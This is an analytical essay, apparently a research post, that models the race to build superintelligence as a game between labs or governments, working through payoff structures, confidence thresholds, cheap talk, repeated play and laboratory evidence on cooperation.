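The running example assumes that D is nine times W, which the post calls a fairly conservative estimate. Several people have disputed this, including a reader who commented that winning might mean directing the resources of much of the universe, which could outweigh the loss of everyone now alive. The reader added that an early superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

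In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a related argument based on the interests of people who already exist. Everyone alive will die without some great medical advance, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In many of the paper's models, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. If W is as large as D on this view, the switch point rises to 50 per cent, and if W is twice D, it rises to 67 per cent.

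The post's author replied that most government leaders leave life extension out of their decisions, though the heads of AI companies might not. This claim is about psychology and could stop being true as the technology improves.

A stronger reply is that long life is a benefit the loser may share. If so, L rises along with W. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing 8 and a disaster −9. Both sides then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint at any risk of disaster up to 50 per cent, which makes the game Deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk is between 50 and 53 per cent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument therefore has a reason to want AI soon, but little reason to call the race a tragedy.

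The argument also depends on the payoff from mutual restraint, which the post sets at 0 because nothing happens. But a pause may only postpone the benefits of AI until the technology is safer. In the running example, if a later and safer AI made mutual restraint worth 0.5 to each side, racing alone would be tempting only if it were worth more than 0.5, so the switch point would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

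### If losing is tolerable

Deadlock can also arise without an enormous prize. Grace asked whether a foreign superintelligence that worked as intended would really be much worse than a domestic one, since any group of humans with such help might end up building a good future. If the answer is no, L is not far below W. With W = 1 and D = 9, the games are as follows:

| Value of losing (L) | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
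|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (as bad as winning is good) | Never, if there is any risk | Below 10% | Above 10% |
| 0 (no worse than a mutual pause) | Below 5.3% | 5.3% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 0.5 (half as good as winning) | Below 7.7% | 7.7% to 10% | Above 10% |

The last column doesn't change, because L has no effect on greed. Above the switch point, a milder defeat makes cooperation easier, since a side that holds back has less to fear from a rival that races. Below it, a milder defeat removes the common interest in holding back. Someone who thinks the risk is 5 per cent and a rival's victory would be bearable should therefore not describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because on those beliefs both sides expect to gain from racing.

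Unequal chances of winning can put only one side in this position. Suppose L is again −1, but one side would win a contested race three times out of four. At any risk below 5.3 per cent, the favourite prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, while the other side prefers mutual restraint, so a treaty to hold back would leave the favourite worse off.

### If the players disagree about the risk

Each player acts on its own estimate of d, and the estimates vary widely. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. It concludes that cooperation should be possible given what the company leaders themselves believe, but "not zero" is too vague to support that conclusion. A leader who privately thinks the risk is 2 per cent would have reason to cooperate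 only if they believed that a disaster would be more than 49 times as bad as winning is good.

In the running example, a player who puts the risk at 5 per cent races whatever the other does, while one who puts it at 20 per cent would pause if the other did. If each knows what the other thinks, both race until the player at 5 per cent changes its estimate. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perceptions and list this as a limitation of their model. They think that to cooperate, the countries would have to agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of coming first.

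Expert surveys do not show which side of the switch point the world is on. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale, depending on the question. An earlier survey found a combined 31 per cent chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent as a reasonable figure for catastrophes that include a permanent loss of control but may fall short of extinction.

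A broader definition of disaster raises d, but it should also lower D, because the added disasters are less severe. A 15 per cent risk of a loss of 9 makes T equal to −0.5, which gives an assurance game. If the 15 per cent instead combines a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 9 with a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 3, T is 0.1 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who takes d from one survey question and D from the worst outcome imaginable will overstate the case for the assurance game.

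### If the risk depends on who builds

The simple model gives every builder the same d, but builders tend to trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but one person reasons that the ice may break if anybody runs and that Bob might run, so it would be better to run first, and more carefully than Bob would.

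If each side in the running example believes that its own AI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance, each sees T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −1.05 and S = −2.6, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If both accepted the average of the two figures, 12.5 per cent, they would be in an assurance game. Greed depends only on a side's opinion of its own AI, so two overconfident developers can end up in a prisoner's dilemma even when the actual risk should have restrained them both. A developer that really is safer may have the same incentive to race, but at most one of the two can be safer than the other.

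The risk may also depend on how many developers are racing. A developer whose rival has stopped can take its time, but two in a close race may both neglect safety. If the risk is 5 per cent with one racer and 20 per cent with two, T is 0.5, R is 0, S is −1.4 and P is −1.8. This is Chicken, in which each side wants to be the only one racing. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

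The post assumes that the loser's AI never gets the chance to do harm. In a reply to a reader, its author accepted that dropping this assumption could turn the upper part of the range into Harmony, where holding back is the best reply whatever the other side does. In the running example, suppose that two racers both finish their AIs and that each AI independently has a chance d of causing the disaster. At d = 0.20, mutual racing carries a 36 per cent risk and is worth −3.24, while holding back against a racer is worth −2.6. Harmony begins at d = W/D, about 11 per cent, so the game is an assurance game only between 10 and 11 per cent.

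Grace found a similar result by letting players divide their effort between speed and safety, with half of each player's safety work also protecting its rival. In one example, an unsafe AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival put everything into speed and was more likely to misuse a victory. The player's best choice was still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making the likely winner safer was worth more than a chance of beating it. The best choice changed with many of the assumptions, so Grace did not offer this as a general rule. The result also depends on the rival using the player's safety work, and a model that treats restraint as simply stopping leaves that out.

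## How much confidence in a rival is enough

Two sides that both prefer a slowdown can still race, because each has to act before it knows what the other will do. In the running example (W = 1, L = −1, D = 9) with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, mutual restraint is worth 0 to each side and mutual racing −1.80. A side that thinks there is a 40 per cent chance its rival will hold back expects −1.56 from holding back and −1.48 from racing, so it races. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent and the payoffs stay the same, it expects −1.30 from holding back and −1.40 from racing, so it holds back.

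### The confidence threshold

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth pR + (1 − p)S, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is therefore better if

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

R − T is the cost of racing by mistake, against a rival who would have held back. P − S is the cost of holding back by mistake, against a rival who races. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold:

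p* = (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

In the payoff model of the previous section, when losing is as bad as winning is good, this reduces to

p* = (1 − d)W/(dD).

| Risk of disaster (d) | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18% | 51% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the switch point of 10 per cent, the assurance game is hardly easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but each side will hold back only if it is almost certain the other will too. Showing that a race is an assurance game therefore shows that restraint is possible, but not that either side could be confident enough to choose it.

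A side's confidence that its rival will hold back also cannot exceed the probability that the rival would be willing to hold back at all. If a side sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is a hard-liner, who would race regardless, it can be at most 80 per cent confident, even if it trusts every other kind of rival completely. At a 12 per cent risk, it needs to be 81 per cent confident, so it races.

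If the sides disagree about the risk, the side with the lower estimate needs more confidence that its rival will hold back. Suppose one side estimates the risk at 12 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would, but the first needs to be 81 per cent confident in its rival's restraint and the second only 44 per cent. If the first is only 70 per cent confident, it will race, and the second, if it knows this, will race too.

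### When racing is the better bet

A player with no idea what the rival will do might treat the two moves as equally likely. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk-dominant if playing it gives the higher expected payoff on that assumption. In a game where both sides have the same payoffs, mutual restraint is risk-dominant if p* is below one half, or equivalently if a player loses more by mistakenly racing than by mistakenly holding back.

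At a 12 per cent risk, a side loses 0.20 by racing when its rival holds back and 0.88 by holding back when its rival races, so racing is risk-dominant. At 20 per cent, the losses are 1.00 and 0.80, so restraint is risk-dominant. The change comes at a risk of about 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, both sides most prefer to hold back together, but racing is the better bet for a side that knows nothing about its rival.

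Harsanyi and Selten's theory usually gave priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, as Crawford (1991) points out in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Here that equilibrium is mutual restraint at any risk above 10 per cent. Harsanyi and Selten used risk dominance only for cases that this rule leaves open. It is also not obvious why a company that has watched its rival for years should assume the rival is equally likely to race or hold back.

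### How small errors favour the safer bet

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, gave a reason to take the coin toss seriously. They studied "global games", in which nobody knows the payoffs exactly and each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of them. In games with two players and two moves, they proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out bad moves step by step end up at the risk-dominant outcome.

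To illustrate the steps with an AI race, suppose two labs each estimate the risk of disaster. Each lab sees only its own estimate, which is within one percentage point of the true risk, with every error in that range equally likely. Neither lab has any other reason to expect a high or low risk.

1. A lab whose estimate is below 10 per cent races, because at that risk racing pays whatever the rival does.
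2. A lab at 11 per cent needs 90 per cent confidence to hold back. There is a one-in-eight chance that its rival's estimate is below 10 per cent, in which case the rival will race. The lab can be at most 87.5 per cent confident, so it races too.
3. Every lab up to 11 per cent now races. A lab at 11.8 per cent needs 83 per cent confidence, but it sees an 18 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is below 11, so it also races.
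4. The line keeps moving up in smaller and smaller steps. A lab right at the line sees an even chance that its rival is below it and will race. The line therefore stops only where an even chance of restraint is enough, at a risk of about 18 per cent.

The same argument works downwards from the highest estimates of risk. If racing costs anything, a lab that thinks disaster is almost certain holds back whatever its rival does. A lab with a slightly lower estimate thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is high enough to make it hold back, so it holds back too, and the same reasoning applies to lower estimates down to 18 per cent. This leaves only one outcome at each level of risk, although the game without errors has two equilibria at every level above 10 per cent.

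This requires surprisingly little doubt. A lab whose estimate is 15 per cent knows that its rival's is at least 13, so it knows that both want mutual restraint. But the rival might be at 13 and suspect that the lab is at 11, and a lab at 11 would have to consider that its rival might be at 9 and certain to race. Each lab knows that the other shares its preference, but there is no minimum estimate that both can take for granted. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the risk-dominant choice as roughly the best response to a uniform belief. A lab at the line holds such a belief, because it thinks its rival is equally likely to be above or below the line.

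Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to real labs. First, the estimates must be private. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) reports later work on these games which found that a sufficiently precise public signal can bring back more than one equilibrium. Two labs that rely on the same published risk assessment may therefore be able to coordinate on restraint at 15 per cent, where two labs with secret assessments would race. Second, the 18 per cent figure comes from a game with two players and two moves. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner) extended the result to any number of players and moves, provided that each player wants to do more of something when others do. A single outcome still survives as the errors in the estimates vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of those errors.

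### What people do in the laboratory

People who play these games for money don't follow either rule. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played two-person stag hunts, usually with a new partner in each round. Under the two sets of payoffs that made hunting the stag risk-dominant, at least 96 per cent of players were hunting it by the eighth round. Under the other payoffs, the share ranged from 0 to 90 per cent.

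One of the eight, by Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001), is especially useful because it held the confidence threshold fixed. In groups of eight, 192 people played 75 rounds of one of three stag hunts, all with a threshold of 80 per cent. The games differed in how much a lone stag hunter lost compared with what a pair gained by hunting stag together instead of hare. The loss was 0.36 times the gain in the mildest version, 0.8 times in the middle one and 8 times in the harshest. By the eighth round, 71, 55 and 31 per cent of players, respectively, were hunting stag. (The first figure includes a later experiment that used the same payoffs.) So the threshold is not the only thing that matters, and people are more cautious when they would lose more from a mistake.

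Apart from scale, the middle version has almost the same payoffs as the running example at a 12 per cent risk. At that risk, theories based on risk dominance predict a race, while theories based on mutual benefit predict restraint. When ordinary people played the middle version, 70 per cent started by hunting stag, but by the eighth round the share varied between groups from one person in eight to seven in eight, so each prediction fitted some groups.

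Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which players faced sixteen stag hunts on one screen in every round. After fifteen rounds, 97 per cent of players hunted stag in the game with the lowest threshold (24 per cent), and 9 per cent did so in the game with the highest (91 per cent). In a game with a threshold of 47 per cent, only 40 per cent hunted stag, even though doing so was risk-dominant. In another, with a threshold of 62 per cent, 20 per cent hunted stag, but the share was high among people who played only that game. Adding moves to make the game more complicated did not reproduce this difference.

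Lowering p* therefore makes restraint more likely, but no value of p* guarantees it. The stakes in these studies were also small. Players in the sixteen-game experiment earned about $34. Each acted alone, with no advisers and no shareholders or government to answer to.

### More than one rival

If a single racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint, a lab with several rivals has to trust all of them. With four rivals who are each 90 per cent reliable and decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. That is enough confidence to justify restraint when the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, but not when it is 12 per cent.

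Working backwards shows how reliable each rival must be. In the running example with five labs, each rival must be about 80 per cent reliable if the risk is 20 per cent, and 95 per cent reliable if the risk is 12 per cent. With only one rival, the figures would be 44 and 81 per cent. The five-lab figures allow for a racer being less likely to win against several competitors, which makes joining a race a little less attractive.

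These numbers depend on the four rivals choosing independently. If they all follow the same regulator, or would all break an agreement for the same reason, they may hold back or race together, and the chance that all four hold back is closer to 90 per cent. But each rival must also judge whether four others will hold back, so a lab that knows a rival wants restraint cannot be sure the rival will choose it.

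Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil tested a game of this kind in 1990, and Crawford describes the results. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

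Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. When the experimenters removed the cost of extra effort, 96 per cent were choosing the highest level by the fifth round, so the students understood how to earn more. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within another five rounds 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort.

The payoffs may explain this. Raising one's effort by a level costs 10 cents and brings in 20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is better than even. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must therefore be about 95 per cent likely to go that high. With a single partner, slightly better than an even chance is enough. When the same students played in fixed pairs, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when they changed partners every round, their choices showed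 no clear trend. Small numbers helped, but so did knowing that they would play the same partner again.

Crawford explained the collapse of the large groups by modeling people who gradually copy whatever has been paying best. In a simplified game with two effort levels, a population that meets in pairs returns to high effort if fewer than half of its members have switched to low effort. If the lowest effort in the whole population sets everyone's pay, one person switching is enough to start a decline to low effort by everyone.

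A race among labs resembles the large group only if every lab can spoil the result. The same experimenters ran other games, with nine players each, in which pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close a player came to it, so one careless player could do little harm. Nearly all of those groups settled at the median they started with, high or low. A lab years behind the leaders may be more like one of these nine players, because its racing would not bring a dangerous system much closer. A modeller who assumes that it can spoil the result will overstate how much confidence the leaders need.

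### When nobody knows what the rival wants

So far, we have assumed that each side knows its rival would rather match restraint than exploit it. In an actual race, this may be the main thing each side doesn't know. Baliga and Sjöström asked what happens when two governments decide whether to build new weapons and each knows only its own preferences.

In their model, two governments that both hold back get 0. A government that holds back while its rival builds suffers a loss h. One that builds pays a cost c, which may be money or political trouble, and gains an advantage g if its rival has held back. (The letters differ from those in the paper, which uses d for the loss.) In the report's terms,

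R = 0, S = −h, T = g − c, P = −c.

Each government knows its own c, but its rival knows only the range of possible costs and how likely each one is. Every possible cost is lower than h, so a government that is sure its rival will build also builds. If c is above g, the government prefers to hold back when its rival does, as in an assurance game. If c is below g, it is a hard-liner. Suppose g is small, so hard-liners are rare.

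Even a few hard-liners can decide the outcome. Suppose h = 10, g = 0.4, and the cost c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 5 per cent of governments are hard-liners. A government with a cost of 0.8 is not a hard-liner, but if it has a 5 per cent chance of facing one, it loses 0.5 on average by holding back and only 0.42 by building. It therefore builds, and so does every other government with a cost below 0.88. Together they make up 11 per cent of all governments.

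Each government can work this out about its rival, and an 11 per cent chance of facing a builder is enough to make more governments build. The share that builds rises to 18 per cent, then 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that neither government is a hard-liner and both would have been content to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström trace the idea to Thomas Schelling, who described an armed householder and an armed burglar meeting at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is afraid of being shot.

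The chain reaches every government if, for every possible cost c, the share of governments whose cost is c or less is at least c/h. The paper calls this the multiplier condition and proves that it makes an arms race the only equilibrium, however small g is. In the example, one hard-liner in a thousand would have the same effect as one in twenty, but in more steps.

If the condition fails and g is small enough, an equilibrium with some restraint exists. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of governments have costs above 5, and the other 5 per cent have costs spread evenly below 5. Hard-liners are now 0.4 per cent of the total. They prompt almost no other governments to build, because few are close to building, and the chain stops with fewer than half a per cent of governments building. Mutual building is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one.

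Rivals in the middle of the range therefore matter more than those at the extremes. To judge whether doubt will end a slowdown, a lab should estimate how many of its potential rivals are nearly hard-liners, as well as how many are hard-liners. Baliga and Sjöström compare their result with an earlier model by Andrew Kydd that had only greedy states and states that wanted security. Without intermediate types, doubt can't spread, so if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm.

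The race is unavoidable in this example because each government's cost could fall anywhere in a wide range, not because of risk dominance. The two governments' costs are independent, whereas in a global game the players' estimates are closely related because both measure the same thing. An AI race probably involves both kinds of uncertainty. Two labs estimating the risk of disaster are estimating the same thing, while the value a chief executive puts on winning is largely personal. The example also assumes that the private cost matters equally whatever the rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström accept is a real restriction. A lab's estimate of d doesn't fit that assumption, because it affects the temptation to race alone much more than it affects the fear of being left behind.

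### What talk can do

Talking before they decide might seem to change nothing if the two governments cannot make binding commitments. Each wants its rival to hold back, whether or not it plans to do so itself, so each has a reason to call itself peaceful. The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection to talk in stag hunts. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious solution, in which tougher governments admit to being hawks and the rest say they are doves, also ends in a race every time.

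They found a stranger arrangement that works because governments in the middle of the range care most about matching their rival's move.

- Normal governments, with high costs, say "dove". They hold back if the rival also says "dove".
- Fairly tough governments, with lower costs, say "hawk". They hold back only if the rival also says "hawk".
- Very tough governments, including every hard-liner, say "dove" and then build.

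If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. No government gains by changing its message. A normal one that said "hawk" would end up in more arms races. A very tough one wants as many rivals as possible to hold back, and saying "dove" persuades most of those that can be persuaded. A fairly tough one dislikes the chance that a rival saying "dove" is lying, and by saying "hawk" it learns for certain what its rival will do. Because the fairly tough governments don't say "dove", there is also a gap in the range of costs among those that do, which stops the chain of doubt from spreading.

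If hard-liners are rare enough, two governments that talk in this way almost always hold back. "Rare enough" can be very demanding, though. In the example with costs between 0 and 8, solving the paper's equations gives these results:

| Share of hard-liners | Both hold back, without talk | Both hold back, with talk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | 44% of the time |
| 1.25% | Never | 62% |
| 0.1% | Never | 86% |

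Even when only one government in a thousand is a hard-liner, about 6 per cent of governments pretend to be doves and then build, because the chance to build safely attracts some that would otherwise have held back. Normal governments accept the danger of meeting a false dove because a race is certain otherwise. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as a historical example of an insincere dove. He agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one and did not intend to keep the agreement.

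There are also equilibria in which players ignore what the others say. The result holds only if g is small. If the gain from racing alone is so large that most players would do it, the game is close to a prisoner's dilemma, and talk achieves nothing. People disagree about whether superintelligence offers such a gain. Those who expect the winner to get a decisive advantage at little risk should expect little from talks, while those who expect a high risk of disaster can hope for more, because that risk makes racing alone unattractive to all but a few.

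### What each side can see

Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours. He thought the situation most dangerous when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because a state then has to act quickly on evidence that fits either a peaceful or an aggressive motive. When defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening anyone.

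The advantage of attack corresponds to the harm a side suffers if it holds back while its rival races. The greater that harm, the more confident the side must be that its rival will hold back too. In the running example at a 20 per cent risk, a side needs 44 per cent confidence if losing the race is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, it needs 71 per cent. If losing is worth half as much as winning, it needs only 17 per cent. A country that could protect itself from a rival's superintelligence would therefore find it easier to hold back, even if it learned nothing new about that rival.

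The ability to read a rival's intentions affects p instead. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt cannot spread if both sides know one side's preferences, because the other side then doesn't have to guess. Suppose, in the example with 5 per cent hard-liners, that everyone can see the second government's cost. If that cost is above 0.88, as it is 89 per cent of the time, the second government can hold back despite a 5 per cent chance of facing a hard-liner. The first government knows this, so it also holds back unless it is a hard-liner. Overall, both can hold back about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when the two governments talk but both costs are hidden.

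Jervis blamed the spiral partly on misunderstanding, and thought leaders could reassure each other if they understood how their defensive measures looked from outside. Baliga and Sjöström are less hopeful, because the governments in their model understand the problem perfectly and still race. They also think offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart in practice. This is likely true of AI too, since a country could use the same data centre to train a system that finds holes in its own networks and one that attacks another country's.

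Knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer, however. The discussion above concerns what a rival wants, but much of what labs and spies find out is how far along it is. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that each know only their own capability run a 3 per cent risk of disaster (with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, as before). If neither knows anyone's capability, there is no risk. If both know both, the risk calculated from the formulas is about 10 per cent, because a team that finds itself only slightly ahead cuts safety to stay there. In an assurance game, an inspector's report that a rival had stopped training would make restraint easier, but a report that the rival was three weeks behind might make it harder.

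## Repeated play: how the future turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem

AI companies and governments choose between restraint and racing again with each budget and each training run, and they can see some of what their rivals did last time. A side that cheats today may therefore suffer for it later, even if no court or inspector punishes it. This can make restraint worthwhile even when each round, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma.

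### The same race, many times over

Suppose two labs play a prisoner's dilemma every round, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a lab puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. At δ = 0.75, a payoff of 1 in every round, starting with this one, is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

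Each lab can follow one of two plans. On the conditional plan, which game theorists call "grim trigger", a lab holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. On the other plan, it always races. The totals at δ = 0.75 are:

- Two conditional labs get 3 in every round, so each gets 12.
- A lab that always races against a conditional one gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 8 in total.
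- Its conditional rival gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 3 in total.
- Two labs that always race get 1 in every round, so each gets 4.

| | Rival is conditional | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditional** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Always race** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is an assurance game, because 12 beats 8 and 4 beats 3. The confidence threshold is

p* = (4 − 3)/((12 − 8) + (4 − 3)) = 0.2.

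A lab should therefore try restraint if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival is conditional. The threshold is low because trusting a racer lowers the lab's payoff by only 1, in the first round, while racing against a conditional rival lowers it by 4.

Skyrms found the same reasoning in Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Hobbes replied that the Foole had ignored the future, because nobody would knowingly accept such a person as a partner again. In Skyrms's version, the payoffs are T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and there is a 60 per cent chance of another round. Two conditional players get 5 each, and a player who always defects against a conditional one gets 4.5. But a player must be at least 67 per cent confident that the other is a conditional player for conditional play to be worthwhile, so a player with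 no idea what the other will do should defect. Skyrms concluded that the future exchanges the prisoner's dilemma for the problem of the stag hunt rather than solving it.

### When restraint is possible, and when it is the better bet

Against a conditional rival, a lab that holds back gets R/(1 − δ) and a lab that races gets T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

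which is 0.5 with the payoffs above. Below this value the repeated game is still a prisoner's dilemma. No other plan can rescue mutual restraint, because racing for ever is the harshest punishment available.

Restraint is risk-dominant, or the better bet, if a lab loses more by wrongly racing than by wrongly holding back. Wrongly holding back costs P − S, since the lab is exploited for only one round. Wrongly racing costs R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ). Comparing the two gives

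δ > (T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 with the same payoffs.

| Discount factor (δ) | Confidence needed (p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

The sucker's payoff, S, appears only in the formula for risk dominance. As in the one-shot assurance game, a lower S makes restraint riskier but doesn't rule it out. If S falls from 0 to −15 and nothing else changes, restraint is still possible when δ is at least 0.5, but it is risk-dominant only when δ is above 0.9.

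The threat to race for ever is also hard to believe, because two labs stuck in a race would both gain from returning to restraint. A milder plan is tit for tat, in which a lab holds back in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Against another tit-for-tat player or a constant racer, it produces the same totals as grim trigger. But it also allows a lab to race once, accept one round of punishment and return to restraint. That lab gains 2 (T − R) now and loses 3 (R − S) in the next round, so δ must be at least 0.67 to deter it. Labs can therefore be more forgiving when the future matters more. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015) similarly conclude in *Prisoners' other Dilemma* that players can be more forgiving the less risky cooperation is, by their measure of that risk.

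### More good outcomes, but no way to choose one

Always racing remains an equilibrium no matter how much the labs care about the future, because a lab that expects its rival to race in every round can do no better than to race too. When δ is above 0.5, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

Repeated play also creates many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for almost any set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. Economists often assume that players will settle on an equilibrium that is best for them. On that assumption, AI labs with a long enough future together will cooperate, but experiments give good reason to reject the assumption.

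### What people do when the game repeats

The most famous evidence for cooperation in repeated games comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. People submitted programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). Tit for tat won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 63.

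Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament 25,000 times, using the surviving programs. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and 31 per cent went to a more elaborate program that usually behaves the same way. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. The tournament is a poor guide to a race that might end soon, because Axelrod's rules gave each move only a 0.35 per cent chance of being the last. In a game expected to last that long, a player needs less than 0.2 per cent confidence that its opponent cooperates conditionally for restraint to be worth trying.

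Laboratory experiments have tested much shorter futures. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, covering more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people. In most of these experiments, two people played a prisoner's dilemma that had a fixed chance of continuing after each round, and when it ended, each started a new game with someone else. Some of the games lasted only one round. The table shows the share of people who cooperated in the first round, according to which threshold the game met.

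| | Their first game | Their seventh | Their fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation not risk-dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation risk-dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in a game played once. With the payoffs above, a δ between 0.5 and 0.6 would therefore do little to increase cooperation. Even risk dominance isn't enough to produce high rates of cooperation. In one game where cooperation was comfortably risk-dominant, with a confidence threshold of 35 per cent, only about a third of players cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game. High rates appeared only when cooperation required very little trust, as in a game with a threshold of 5 per cent, where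 the rate was 86 per cent.

One of the pooled experiments used the example above with rescaled payoffs and δ = 0.75. Players needed only 20 per cent confidence, yet only about half cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game. Another experiment used the same δ and the same game except for the sucker's payoff, which was equivalent to −15. Cooperation was still an equilibrium, but players needed 80 per cent confidence, and almost nobody cooperated.

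The game with the very low sucker's payoff comes from Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They used a few general principles for choosing among equilibria to derive the same threshold that the risk-dominance formula gives. When they changed payoffs in ways that moved this threshold and the lower one differently, cooperation changed in line with their threshold rather than the lower one.

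Talking beforehand may let players cooperate below the risk-dominance threshold. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, let players talk before they chose. In Andres's theory, cooperation should start at the risk-dominance threshold if talking leaves players as unsure of each other as before, and at the lower threshold if it removes their doubts. The experiments were consistent with this. Below the lower threshold, talking cannot make restraint stable, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still gains by cheating.

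Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most of the plans people followed, which suggests that comparing a conditional plan with constant racing is a reasonable simplification. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, disagrees about the details, arguing that people cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random when only one player cooperated.

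### A game that labs will play once

People responded more to the chance of future rounds as they gained experience. Using the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how much first-round cooperation in a typical game would increase if the chance of another round rose from about 10 to 90 per cent. It would rise from 49 to 62 per cent among people playing their first repeated game, but from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth. People were also more willing to cooperate after a long game, and 12 percentage points more likely to do so if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round.

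AI developers cannot run the race to superintelligence fifteen times and learn from the results, so the modest effect among beginners may be the better guide to their behavior. But executives and diplomats have spent years in other repeated dealings, often with the same people, whereas laboratory subjects play against strangers.

Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. If two labs know which round is the last, both race in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Since both will race in the last round anyway, they have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People don't reason this far at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) report in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that players tend to cooperate until some round near the end and then defect, and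 that they defect earlier as they gain experience. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of the same average length with a fixed end.

### Cheating that nobody sees at once

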